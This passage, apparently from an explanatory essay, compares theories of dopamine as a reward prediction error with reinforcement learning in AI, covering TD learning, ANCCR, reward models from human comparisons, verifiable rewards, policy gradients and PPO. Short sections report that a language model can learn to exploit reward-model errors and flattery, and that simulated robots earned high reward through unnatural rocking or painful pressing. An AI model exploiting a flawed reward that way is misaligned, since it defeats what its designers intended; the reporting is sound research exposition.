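Liebana and colleagues then found that stimulating dopamine release taught mice something narrower than real reward did. In five mice that used one pattern, stimulation after wrong choices reduced accuracy only when the pattern they used was on the screen. Extra water after wrong choices affected all types of trial, most strongly those in which the mouse relied on the pattern being absent.

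To explain the results, the researchers built a small deep network, meaning one with more than one layer of adjustable connections. The first layer learned how much weight to give each input, using an error based on all the inputs. The second layer had one pathway for the patterns and another for everything that stayed the same from trial to trial, each with its own partial error. The dopamine recordings matched the partial error in the pattern pathway. A network with only one adjustable layer did not develop the one-sided strategies. A deep network with a single shared error did, but it could not explain why dopamine and water had different effects.

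The deep network also explained why early habits mattered so much. Its learning slowed near saddle points, where the average update is zero even though better settings of the connections exist. An early bias to one side led the network toward a particular series of these points. But the researchers had to choose the wiring carefully, and a version with every connection available did not reproduce the data. The recordings also do not show how the brain would deliver the total error that the first layer needs.

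### Looking back for causes

Namboodiri's group has proposed a more radical alternative, called adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR). In ANCCR, animals learn about reward by looking back from an important event to find its cause, then using that cause to predict what will happen next. Similarly, someone who falls ill after eating at a new restaurant may blame the restaurant and avoid it in future.

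When a reward arrives, the learner checks a fading memory of recent events for cues that came before it. It then subtracts how often each cue is in memory at any other time. A clock that ticks all day comes before every reward, but it also comes before everything else, so it gets no credit. Next, the learner turns this backward association into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

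Suppose there are 100 cues and 10 rewards, and a cue comes before every reward. Looking back from a reward, the learner always finds a cue, so the backward association is 1. But a reward follows only 10 of the 100 cues, so the forward association is 1 × 10/100 = 0.1. The learner combines the two associations into one score and adjusts it for what other cues already explain. Dopamine represents the adjusted score. A high score marks an event as important enough to look back from, so once a cue has become important, the learner can search for its cause too.

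Huijeong Jeong, Namboodiri and colleagues published the ANCCR model in 2022 with 11 experiments, and it predicted dopamine release better than the classic TD model in all of them. In one, mice repeatedly received unexpected sugar. Their dopamine response grew with repetition, as ANCCR predicts, whereas the classic model predicts that it will shrink.

Supporters of TD learning reply that the 2022 study tested only simple versions of their theory. Joe Paton's group reran the tests and found that TD models could explain most of the data, but had not published this work when he described it to The Transmitter. TD learning also explains some results more easily than ANCCR does. ANCCR does not produce the brief rises and dips that followed the jumps in virtual reality, and it needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when a more likely reward fails to arrive. Namboodiri answers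 that TD learning is now a family of models, and that no single model has explained all the results. If researchers can always choose new states to fit new data, it is hard to see what could prove the family wrong.

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment designed to distinguish the two theories. Mice learned that one odor led to water 75% of the time. The researchers then added water on trials that had been blank. For one group the added water came without warning, and for another a new odor came first. In both groups, the chance of water on trials without the first odor rose from 0 to 50%, so the difference in the chance of water with and without that odor fell from 75 to 25 percentage points.

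If this difference alone drove learning, both groups should have changed equally. But only the mice that received water without warning licked less after the first odor, and their dopamine response to it fell much more than the other group's. TD learning can explain this through the value of the time between trials, which rises when water can arrive at any moment. For example, if the odor has a value of 0.7 and the value of the time between trials rises from 0.1 to 0.4, then with γ = 1 the error at the odor falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The time between trials gains less value when an odor precedes every reward, because the water is then always at least a few seconds away.

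ANCCR predicted similar changes in both groups. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of its settings, and none gave the right pattern. Some TD models also failed. One with no states between trials predicted no change, and one with perfect timing between trials predicted a similar drop in both groups. The best TD model assumed that a mouse estimates whether the next trial is still far off or about to begin. Namboodiri criticizes this freedom to choose the states. To address this kind of concern, Qian and colleagues used TD errors to train small neural networks that received only the odors and rewards as input. The networks developed similar internal states and reproduced the results.

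In a preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), Namboodiri's group replied that the mice may have treated the two water odors as partly interchangeable. If so, every announced reward still followed a familiar kind of cue, which protected what the mice had learned about the first odor. With this generalization, ANCCR can account for the result. But the addition is much like the ones Namboodiri objects to in TD models, and the preprint acknowledges that neither theory includes generalization naturally.

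The preprint's new experiments are a stronger challenge. Mice learned that either of two tones could lead to sugar water. One group then heard the first tone repeatedly without reward. These mice stopped licking after it but relearned it within a few trials when the rewards returned, so they had not forgotten. Another group heard the unrewarded first tone alternate with the second tone, which still led to sugar water half the time. These mice relearned the first tone as slowly as they had originally learned it, and 40% never did. ANCCR predicts this because the memory that a reward follows the first tone can weaken only when rewards arrive without that tone.

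Suppressing dopamine when those rewards arrived preserved the memory. Rewards after the second tone weakened the memory of the first even when they came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to it. Timing should have mattered more under a rival explanation, in which mice keep the old memory because they decide, when rewards stop, that they are in a new situation. The kind of TD-trained network that had succeeded for Qian and colleagues did not explain the difference between the first two groups.

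Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested another prediction from the same laboratory. Mice with about 60 seconds between trials needed an average of 94 trials to learn that a tone predicted sugar water, while mice with about 600 seconds between trials needed only 8.8. Both groups needed about the same total training time, so the extra trials did not help the first group learn sooner. This pattern held for gaps from 30 to 600 seconds, but not for gaps of an hour, where mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3. Giving mice only six trials a day without lengthening the gaps did not speed up learning, so the number of trials per day did not explain the difference.

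In ANCCR, the backward association changes only when a reward arrives, so each update must be larger when rewards are rarer to cover the same stretch of past experience. The TD model that Burke and colleagues tested has no such rule and fit much worse, scoring 445.5 against 347.2 for ANCCR (lower is better). When they gave a TD model the same learning-rate rule, its score improved to 352.7. Most of ANCCR's advantage on this measure therefore came from that rule, although the adjusted TD model still did not match the dopamine responses or keep the total training time constant.

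The dispute remains open. The experiments with announced rewards favor TD learning unless ANCCR includes generalization, but existing TD models have not explained the 2026 results. Much of the new evidence for ANCCR comes from the laboratory that proposed it, so replication by other laboratories would be especially useful.

### Dopamine as a learning rate

Another rival theory begins with policy learning, in which an animal adjusts its actions directly according to how well they worked, without first learning to predict reward. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, propose that dopamine controls how much the animal learns from each attempt. A separate performance error determines the direction:

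change in policy = learning rate × performance error

In one experiment, a tone announced sweet water, and mice gradually learned to collect it faster. The performance error was how much faster or slower a mouse collected the water than expected. Mice with larger early dopamine responses to the water ended up preparing less for it and collecting it more slowly (r = 0.81 between early dopamine and final delay). If dopamine bursts were the error that drives learning, larger early bursts should have helped the mice learn to collect the water faster.

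The most direct test used brief stimulation that roughly doubled the normal dopamine response to water. One group of five mice received it only on trials when they had licked before the water came, and another group of six only when they had not. If dopamine simply reinforced behavior, stimulation after early licking should have increased early licking. The learning-rate theory predicts that it should reduce it. A mouse that already licks early is doing nearly as well as it can, so its performance errors on those trials tend to be negative. If the error is −0.1, doubling the learning rate from 1 to 2 changes the update from −0.1 to −0.2, which discourages licking more strongly. On trials without early licking, the errors tend to be positive, so the same stimulation should encourage it. Both groups changed in the directions the learning-rate theory predicts.

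Much stronger and longer stimulation reversed the result and made mice lick more. Coddington and colleagues could explain this only with the added assumption that very large dopamine signals also change the performance error. They suggest that experiments with strong stimulation may make dopamine look more like a prediction error than it normally is. In one of their tests, strong stimulation taught dopamine neurons to respond to a light that came before it, but stimulation matched to a natural reward had not done so after five sessions. Campbell and colleagues saw such learning with matched stimulation, but the responses were small and training lasted up to 30 days. Both accounts could also be right, with different parts of the brain relying more on one or the other.

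### Wanting and liking

All these theories are about learning, but dopamine may also affect what an animal does immediately. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, call this effect incentive salience, or "wanting". A cue with incentive salience attracts attention and makes an animal work to get the reward. Wanting in this sense is separate from liking, the pleasure of the reward, and does not require conscious desire.

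The evidence that wanting and liking are separate comes partly from facial expressions. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge and Robinson found that rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum no longer sought food and would starve without help, yet still reacted to sugar as though they liked it. Mice with unusually high dopamine went after sweet food more eagerly but did not seem to like it more.

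Wanting can also change before any new learning takes place. In a 2013 experiment by Berridge and Mike Robinson, rats learned that a lever appeared just before an unpleasantly salty solution entered their mouths, and they backed away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, even though they had not yet tasted the salt while craving it. A simple TD model would still give the lever its old negative value. The brain must have combined what it had learned with the body's current needs, but a learner that knew which taste the lever predicted could do this without dopamine playing a special role.

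Small increases in dopamine do not always make an animal more eager. When Coddington and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons at the start of a familiar cue, mice licked no more than usual on that trial (2.3 licks per second with and without stimulation). The mice already knew the task and it took little effort, so the result does not rule out an effect on harder work or on the choice of what to pursue.

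### Consequences for the comparison with AI

Some of these findings would leave the comparison with AI mostly unchanged. Neurons with limited inputs can still produce an ordinary TD error together. Ramps affect how value changes as a reward approaches, but do not require a different kind of signal. Responses to threats and new stimuli suggest that animals learn about more than reward, and developers can also train AI systems on several objectives.

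The rival theories would change the comparison more. If dopamine sets a learning rate, its closest counterpart in AI training is the size of each update, not the reward or the error. Extra dopamine would then strengthen whatever the animal was already learning, even if it was learning to stop doing something, so it would be a poor guide to what happens when an AI system receives too much reward. If ANCCR is right, dopamine resembles a TD error in many experiments but isn't one. Reinforcement learning algorithms would work just as well under either theory, but dopamine would be much weaker evidence about them.

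Two of the other findings matter even if dopamine does carry a reward prediction error. Action prediction errors can strengthen a habit without further input from reward, so not everything an animal does can be traced to its reward signal. Incentive salience matters most for claims about motives, because dopamine seems to immediately influence what an animal pursues, whereas the error in standard AI training affects a system's behavior only by changing its parameters.

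## Where the reward comes from: innate drives, human ratings and reward models

A prediction error compares a reward with an expectation, and the TD formula takes the reward as given. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that reinforcement learning works the same way whatever the source of the reward. This makes it widely useful, but it doesn't explain why anything is rewarding.

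The juice that a researcher gives an animal in a dopamine experiment is rewarding only because the animal's brain responds to it in a particular way, so Singh and colleagues consider all rewards internal. Primary rewards are innate and evolved because they helped animals reproduce. An animal learns to value secondary rewards because they predict primary ones, as people may learn to value money because it buys food.

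### Why innate rewards differ from reproductive success

Evolution favors animals that leave more descendants, but a reward for having descendants would come far too late to teach a young animal anything. Singh and colleagues looked for better rewards by simulating a creature on a 36-square grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness was the number of time steps on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but the creature could not eat while thirsty, and after each drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step.

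The creature learned from reward, not from fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, or rules for how much reward each situation brings, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The simplest rule, which rewarded the creature only when it was not hungry, did very poorly. The best rule gave −0.05 when the creature was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Every rule that beat the best fitness-based one also penalized thirst, although thirst did not count toward fitness. The penalty had to be about the right size, because rules that made drinking too rewarding kept the creature hydrated but lowered its fitness.

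Even this simple artificial world shows that rewarding the goal itself is not always the best way to get an agent to reach it. An agent that learns slowly and has only one short lifetime does better when it is rewarded for useful steps along the way.

### The Learning and Steering Subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed an account of which parts of the brain supply these rewards. In *Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026), he divides the brain into parts that learn their contents from scratch and parts that don't. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at birth and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies most of what it does. It runs some reflexes by itself and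 sends the Learning Subsystem its reward. In TD terms, the Steering Subsystem supplies r, and the Learning Subsystem learns the values and the policy.

On this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status largely because similar learning machinery receives different rewards. Likewise, one algorithm can learn chess or Go depending on its reward and input.

Byrnes supports the division with an argument about the senses. A dark shape growing overhead often means that a bird is attacking, and mice have an innate circuit that makes them run. This circuit cannot rely on the visual cortex to detect the shape, because the visual cortex learns its own categories and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a growing dark shape. The reaction therefore needs a separate, innate detector, and the brainstem has its own visual area, the superior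 colliculus.

The same argument makes it hard to explain why people find debt, popularity and professional embarrassment strongly motivating, since an innate circuit cannot contain any of these concepts. Byrnes proposes a set of learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the Steering Subsystem from whatever the Learning Subsystem currently represents. For example, a baby laughs when tickled because an innate circuit detects a hint of danger in an otherwise safe situation. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns of thought come before laughter, and years later a joke about an awkward dinner can set off the same circuit.

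Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research, a science nonprofit, presents the evidence for this account in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would make sense if the innate part of the brain needs many specialized circuits and the learning part needs only a general-purpose one. Other laboratories have found cell groups in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company or that control mating. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, each connected to its own compartment of the brain's learning center, so even a small brain seems to use several training signals. These findings fit the theory but don't test Thought Assessors directly, and Marblestone acknowledges that the assessors' biology and algorithms are not fully worked out.

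Critics have objected that the account sounds like the triune brain, a popular theory from the 1960s and 70s in which newer layers of the brain sit on a reptilian core. Byrnes agrees that the triune brain is wrong, because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all its layers. In his account, both subsystems are ancient and have grown more elaborate together.

A more serious disagreement concerns learning from scratch. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes names Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Joshua Tenenbaum among those who would probably reject the idea, because they think the cortex contains innate knowledge. In the review *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli, Marblestone and colleagues explain that the human genome holds about 1 gigabyte of information, whereas a full list of the brain's connections might take 10¹⁵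 bits, more than 100,000 times as much. The genome therefore cannot list every connection, but this does not settle the matter, because it can contain compact rules for wiring the brain. Mineault and colleagues think such rules give animals a great deal of useful structure before they learn anything.

It is also unclear how many human motives have an innate reward of their own. Byrnes argues that even friendship and a sense of justice ultimately depend on the Steering Subsystem. He notes that if programmers permanently set the reward of MuZero, a game-playing program, to zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. This shows that such a learner needs some reward, but not that it needs a specific reward for friendship. Seth Herd, who has built computational models of the dopamine system, looked for hard evidence that curiosity and social approval are primary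 rewards rather than learned ones. He writes in the discussion below his essay *Human preferences as RL critic values* that he found none.

### Finding out what the brain rewards

Marblestone thinks these questions matter for AI as well. He divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that researchers have largely mastered the first two but barely explored the third. If he is right, the most useful thing AI could still take from neuroscience is the brain's training signals rather than how it learns. He adds that Byrnes expects future AI to resemble the brain more closely than language models do, and that if language models turn out to be enough, Byrnes's account has little to offer AI safety.

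Copying the brain's rewards would require knowing what they are. According to Mineault and colleagues, surprisingly little research examines how the brain encodes its intrinsic rewards. Most studies use a single external reward chosen by the experimenter, but the brain combines many, including food, water, sleep and affection. These rewards change over a lifetime and from hour to hour. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty animal but stops being rewarding once the animal has drunk enough. Food never quite stops being rewarding, perhaps because the body can store fat but not much water.

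The dopamine response to food also depends on recent experience. Herd notes that four food pellets cause a large response in an animal that has never received more than four, but a response only about 40% as large in one that has recently received ten. A pellet's worth to the brain is therefore hard to specify, because it depends on what the animal has eaten and what it is used to getting.

One way to look for the brain's rewards is to work backward from dopamine. Rearranging the TD formula gives

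r = δ + V(now) − γV(next)

Suppose water arrives and dopamine signals an error of 0.2, with a value of 0.8 before the water and 0 after it. The reward must then be 1. But a researcher who wrongly estimates the earlier value at 0.5 will calculate a reward of 0.7. This calculation also assumes that the recorded neurons carry the complete error, which is doubtful if each neuron receives only part of the information.

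Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers rewards from behavior. Its main problem is that many rewards can explain the same choice. Someone who walks past a café may dislike coffee, or may have just had some. Existing methods also work only in small, simplified settings and make doubtful assumptions about how rationally people act.

Researchers can also train artificial networks on different objectives and check which network's internal activity best matches the brain's. But a good match doesn't necessarily reveal the brain's objective. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English predicted listeners' brain responses to podcasts equally well, even though the listeners spoke only English. Mineault and colleagues found that scores for matching the visual system had barely improved in six years.

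Birdsong is the best-understood case. A songbird's dopamine neurons signal errors that depend on how closely the bird's singing matches its memory of an adult's song. The reward comes entirely from this comparison inside the brain, which suggests that evolution can give an animal a way to produce rewards without specifying each one.

### From human comparisons to a score

AI developers face the opposite problem. They choose the reward, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids the need for one by asking people to compare answers. Lambert (2025) describes the usual method in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model on many such choices. This is usually another language model,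 altered so that it produces a single number, the score, instead of text. It turns two scores into a prediction of the rater's choice:

P(A preferred) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a larger gap moves it closer to 0 or 1. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is 0.73.

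Training makes the choices that raters actually made more probable under the model. The loss for each comparison is −log of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. For the scores above, it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The size and direction of the correction depend on a simple difference, the outcome (1 if the rater chose A, 0 if not) minus the predicted probability. If training could adjust the two scores directly, with a step size of 1, a single comparison would change them like this:

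| Rater's choice | Outcome minus prediction | New score A | New score B | New probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 | 2.27 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| B | 0 − 0.73 = −0.73 | 1.27 | 1.73 | 0.39 |

In practice, training adjusts the reward model's parameters, which also changes the scores of other answers. But the correction has the same form as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, and a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. If 73% of raters prefer A, the errors average zero once the model predicts that A will be chosen 73% of the time, and the scores stop changing.

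A reward model therefore learns from prediction errors, but the errors are in predicting what raters choose, not how much reward the learner receives. It is trained with supervised learning and receives no reward for correct predictions. The language model learns from the reward model's scores later, through a separate update.

Only the difference between two scores affects the reward model's prediction of which answer a rater will prefer, so scores of 102 and 101 make the same prediction as 2 and 1. A rater who thinks both answers are terrible still has to pick one, and the reward model cannot distinguish this choice from one between two excellent answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as a proxy trained on comparisons, not an absolute measuring device. The scores reflect whatever influenced the raters, which may include flattery.

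*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out another limit of the formula, which assumes that preferences can be put in order. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. The model fits them best by giving every answer the same score, so it predicts 0.5 for each pair when the actual share is two thirds.

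### Rewards checked by a program

For some tasks a program can check the result, so developers do not need a reward model. Code can get a reward of 1 if it passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails, and a math answer can get 1 if it matches the known solution. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and describes it as the newest type of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The reward no longer depends on raters' preferences, but this works only when someone can define success in advance.

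It is still a proxy, because a person or another program has to write the check. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and its fellows program, shows how much a robot's success can depend on the way its reward is written. The paper compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, a simulated robot trains on it, and the language model revises the code based on the results. In one run, a language model wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button. The robot succeeded 89% of the time when trained on the best of them and never when trained on the worst.

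The researchers also compared the reward functions supplied with several standard robot tasks with their own judgments of the robots' behavior. Among 67 trained humanoids, 9 earned more than 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. To check whether training was to blame, the researchers wrote simple scripts that hopped backward or rocked in place, and these earned about as much. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people rated the robots, both researchers on the study, but rocking in place is clearly not walking. The reward functions accurately measured something that was not quite what the designers wanted.

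### Matching the sources of reward

There are at least three ways to line up these sources of reward in brains and in AI.

| Proposal | In animals or people | In AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution as designer | Reproductive success shapes innate reward | The designer's intent shapes the reward model or check |
| Rater as source of reward | The Steering Subsystem supplies reward | Human raters supply reward |
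| Preferences as values | A person's preferences | A critic's estimates of future reward |

Evolution resembles an AI designer in that each sets a reward that another process learns from. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a reward function as aligned with evolution when maximizing the reward also maximizes fitness. Developers similarly want a reward that is maximized by the behavior they intended. But a reward can also favor behavior that doesn't maximize fitness or that developers didn't intend, and the learner responds only to the reward. The loop in which a language model writes, tests and revises a reward also closely resembles Singh and colleagues' search through 3,240 reward functions.

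Unlike evolution, the designers of an AI system have intentions, although they may not be able to state them precisely. "Evolution's goal" is only shorthand for which animals left descendants, and the best reward changes as other animals and the environment change. Evolution also needs generations to change an innate drive, but if a reward model favors long answers, developers can collect new comparisons and retrain it before the next round of training.

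A reward model also lacks the flexibility of innate rewards, which can change within an animal's lifetime. A standard reward model has no bodily state, so it gives the same answer to a prompt the same score no matter how often the answer is repeated. It has no equivalent of satiety, which may act as a restraint in animals.

The information behind the reward comes from human raters, but a reward model normally scores the answers that the language model produces during reinforcement learning. The language model can therefore learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, even ones that no rater would have made. Raters also provide choices rather than amounts of reward, and those choices may not be based on reward alone.

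Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested this last point in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. The standard formula assumes that people compare the total reward in two stretches of behavior. The researchers proposed that people compare regret instead, meaning how far each stretch fell short of the best possible decisions. For a single step without chance events or discounting, regret is

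V(now) − (r + V(next))

where V is the value under the best policy. This is the TD error with its sign reversed.

Suppose two travelers start five steps from a destination, and each step earns a reward of −1. After two steps, one is three steps away and the other, who went the wrong way, is seven steps away. Both have a total reward of −2, so the standard formula predicts no preference. The first traveler's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second's is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret formula predicts that people will prefer the first. When Knox and colleagues collected people's choices about movement on a grid, regret predicted them better than total reward did.

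In a follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that if people judge by regret, a reward model learns something close to an advantage, with the best available action as the baseline. They extend this argument to language models. The distinction matters less when raters compare two complete answers to the same prompt, because both start from the same point and nothing follows them, so the two formulas agree. The formulas can differ in a long conversation, where a reply may be good because it makes later replies more useful.

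Herd proposes more broadly that when people say they value something, the brain is doing much the same as a critic in reinforcement learning. In the extreme version, even the idea of freedom triggers dopamine release in someone who values it. If so, the critic in an AI system might give developers a convenient place to read and adjust what the system pursues. Herd admits that they would still have to work out which internal activity represents which idea, and that the values might shift later.

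The proposal explains how people can care about things no innate circuit recognizes, because a critic can attach value to anything that predicts reward. The direct evidence is much narrower and comes mostly from animals making short, simple predictions, such as food three seconds after a light. Brain scans show that money and social approval activate similar regions in people, which is consistent with the proposal but does not show that preferences are values learned by a critic.

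A commenter objected that heroin would strongly excite his reward system, yet he does not prefer it. He thought his preference against heroin lies in the policy, which his whole life has shaped. Herd replied that the critic also evaluates predicted consequences, and assigns a very low value to withdrawal and a ruined life. Herd accepted that habits can run without the critic, and the commenter accepted that the critic had trained the policy. The example shows that innate reward is a poor guide to what a person prefers, since heroin would be just as rewarding to someone who has decided never to try it.

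If Herd is even roughly right, RLHF turns raters' learned values into the AI system's counterpart of an innate drive. A rater's preference for one answer already includes a forecast, learned over a lifetime, of what a good answer leads to. The reward model copies the results of that forecast, and the language model receives them as its basic reward but lacks the experience that could correct them.

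## Which part of AI training corresponds to the prediction error

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, and most stages involve a prediction and an error. The prediction may be of the next word in a text, a rater's choice between two answers, or the score an answer will get. Only an error in predicting the score is a reward prediction error, and some of the most common training methods do not include a learned prediction of the score.

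### Pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe this as self-supervised learning, because the right answers come from the text itself and not from human labels. The loss for each token is

loss = −log P(actual next token)

Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the", and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5 and "roof" a probability of 0.1. The loss is 0.69 if the next word is "mat" and 2.30 if it is "roof". Training lowers the average loss, which is the same as finding the probabilities that make the training text most likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads in 17 of 20 tosses, a result that is most likely if the probability of heads is 17/20, or 0.85.

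The size of each correction depends on a prediction error. A language model calculates a number for every possible token, then converts these numbers into probabilities. Suppose it gives "mat" a probability of 0.5 and "roof" a probability of 0.1. If "roof" comes next, training raises the number for "roof" in proportion to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and lowers the number for "mat" in proportion to 0.5. An unexpected word therefore changes the model more than an expected one, much as Kamin's rats learned more from an unexpected shock. But this training involves no reward. The error depends on how probable the model thought the word was, not on whether the word was good, so the model learns to predict foolish text in the same way as wise text.

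The dopamine signal with the formula most similar to the pretraining error is the action prediction error that Greenstreet and colleagues found in the tail of the mouse striatum. Both errors are 1 minus a predicted probability, and neither includes reward. But the mouse's error is about its own action, whereas a model in pretraining predicts words that someone else wrote.

Developers often continue with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same loss to examples of good answers. People choose what the model should imitate, but the error still measures how far the model's predictions are from the text.

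### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning treats writing an answer as a series of actions. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes the state as the prompt plus everything written so far, and each action as adding a token. The reward is 0 at every step until the last, when the finished answer gets its score.

The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise the expected score fastest. For one prompt, it is

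∇J = E[R ∇log π(answer)]

Here π(answer) is the probability the model gives to an answer, R is the answer's score, and E means the average over all the answers the model might write. The term ∇log π(answer) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make an answer more likely. Supervised fine-tuning moves them in the same direction when the answer is one of its examples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses this similarity to write several training methods as one formula. The methods differ in where the answers come from and in the number that multiplies this direction. The number is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning and depends on the score in reinforcement learning.

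Developers rarely use the raw score. They first subtract a baseline, b, which doesn't change the expected gradient as long as it doesn't depend on which answer the model writes. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the short proof:

E[b ∇log π(answer)] = b Σ π(answer) ∇log π(answer) = b Σ ∇π(answer) = b ∇1 = 0

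The second step works because π∇log π equals ∇π. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so changing the parameters cannot change their sum. If b depended on the answer, it could not be moved outside the sum. In the extreme case, if b equals each answer's own score, R − b is always 0 and the model learns nothing.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write answer A, which scores 11, or answer B, which scores 10. Its only parameter is the log-odds of A, so ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

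| Baseline | Update after writing A | Update after writing B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 | 10 × (−0.5) = −5 | 0.25 |
| 10.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | −0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 | 0.25 |

On average, both versions make A more likely by the same amount. With a baseline of 10.5, every attempt moves the model toward A. Without a baseline, each update pushes the model strongly toward whichever answer it wrote, and A's small advantage shows up only over many attempts.

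The baseline in this example is the expected score, so R − b is a reward prediction error. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) points out that using the advantage, which subtracts the expected reward, gives almost the least noise possible. But prediction has a different role here than in TD learning, where the prediction is what is being learned and a wrong one is a failure. A wrong baseline adds noise but doesn't change what the policy learns on average.

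This proof may not hold exactly in real training systems. According to Han and Hu, the software that writes the answers often assigns them slightly different probabilities than the software that updates the model. Developers correct for this by weighting each answer by the ratio of the two probabilities, and they usually limit extreme ratios. With those limits, adding the same constant to every score can change what the model learns.

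### PPO and its critic

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the method that most closely matches the standard account of dopamine, because it uses a critic that learns to predict reward. When developers use PPO with a reward model, the usual objective, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), combines the expected score with a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

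J = E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))]

Here π_ref is the starting model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model has become 20 times as likely to write an answer. The penalty is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 20, or about 0.3, so a score of 2 counts as about 1.7.

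This penalty compares two probabilities of the same answer and does not depend on how good the answer is, so it is not a prediction error. It is also optional in reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *AgentMath* (2025) both leave it out so that the model explores more.

The critic looks at the partial answer after each token and estimates the reward still to come. Each token therefore has a TD error, δ, with the same formula as in animal learning. If the model writes a promising line, the critic's estimate rises and the error is positive, even though no score has arrived yet. A dopamine neuron likewise responds to a cue before the juice. PPO then usually combines the errors from the present token onward into an advantage, with a formula from Schulman and colleagues:

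A = δ(now) + γλ δ(next) + (γλ)² δ(the one after) + …

Here λ is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the λ in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. At λ = 0, the advantage is a single TD error. At λ = 1, the critic's later estimates cancel out, and the advantage is the total reward from this point on minus V(now).

For example, suppose a model solves a math problem in three steps and gets a reward of 1 for the correct answer. The critic's estimate is 0.5 at the start, rises to 0.8 after the first step, and falls to 0.4 after a second step that looks like a mistake. With γ = 1 and no drift penalty, the advantages are:

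| Step | Value before | Value after | Reward | TD error (λ = 0) | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At λ = 0, training discourages the second step because the critic scored it poorly, whereas at λ = 1, training encourages it because the answer turned out to be right. If the critic's score was wrong, a low λ trains the model to avoid a good step. Schulman and colleagues show that an inaccurate critic biases the policy gradient when λ is below 1, but affects only the noise when λ is 1. With a low λ, the critic's scores therefore influence what the model learns as well as reducing noise.

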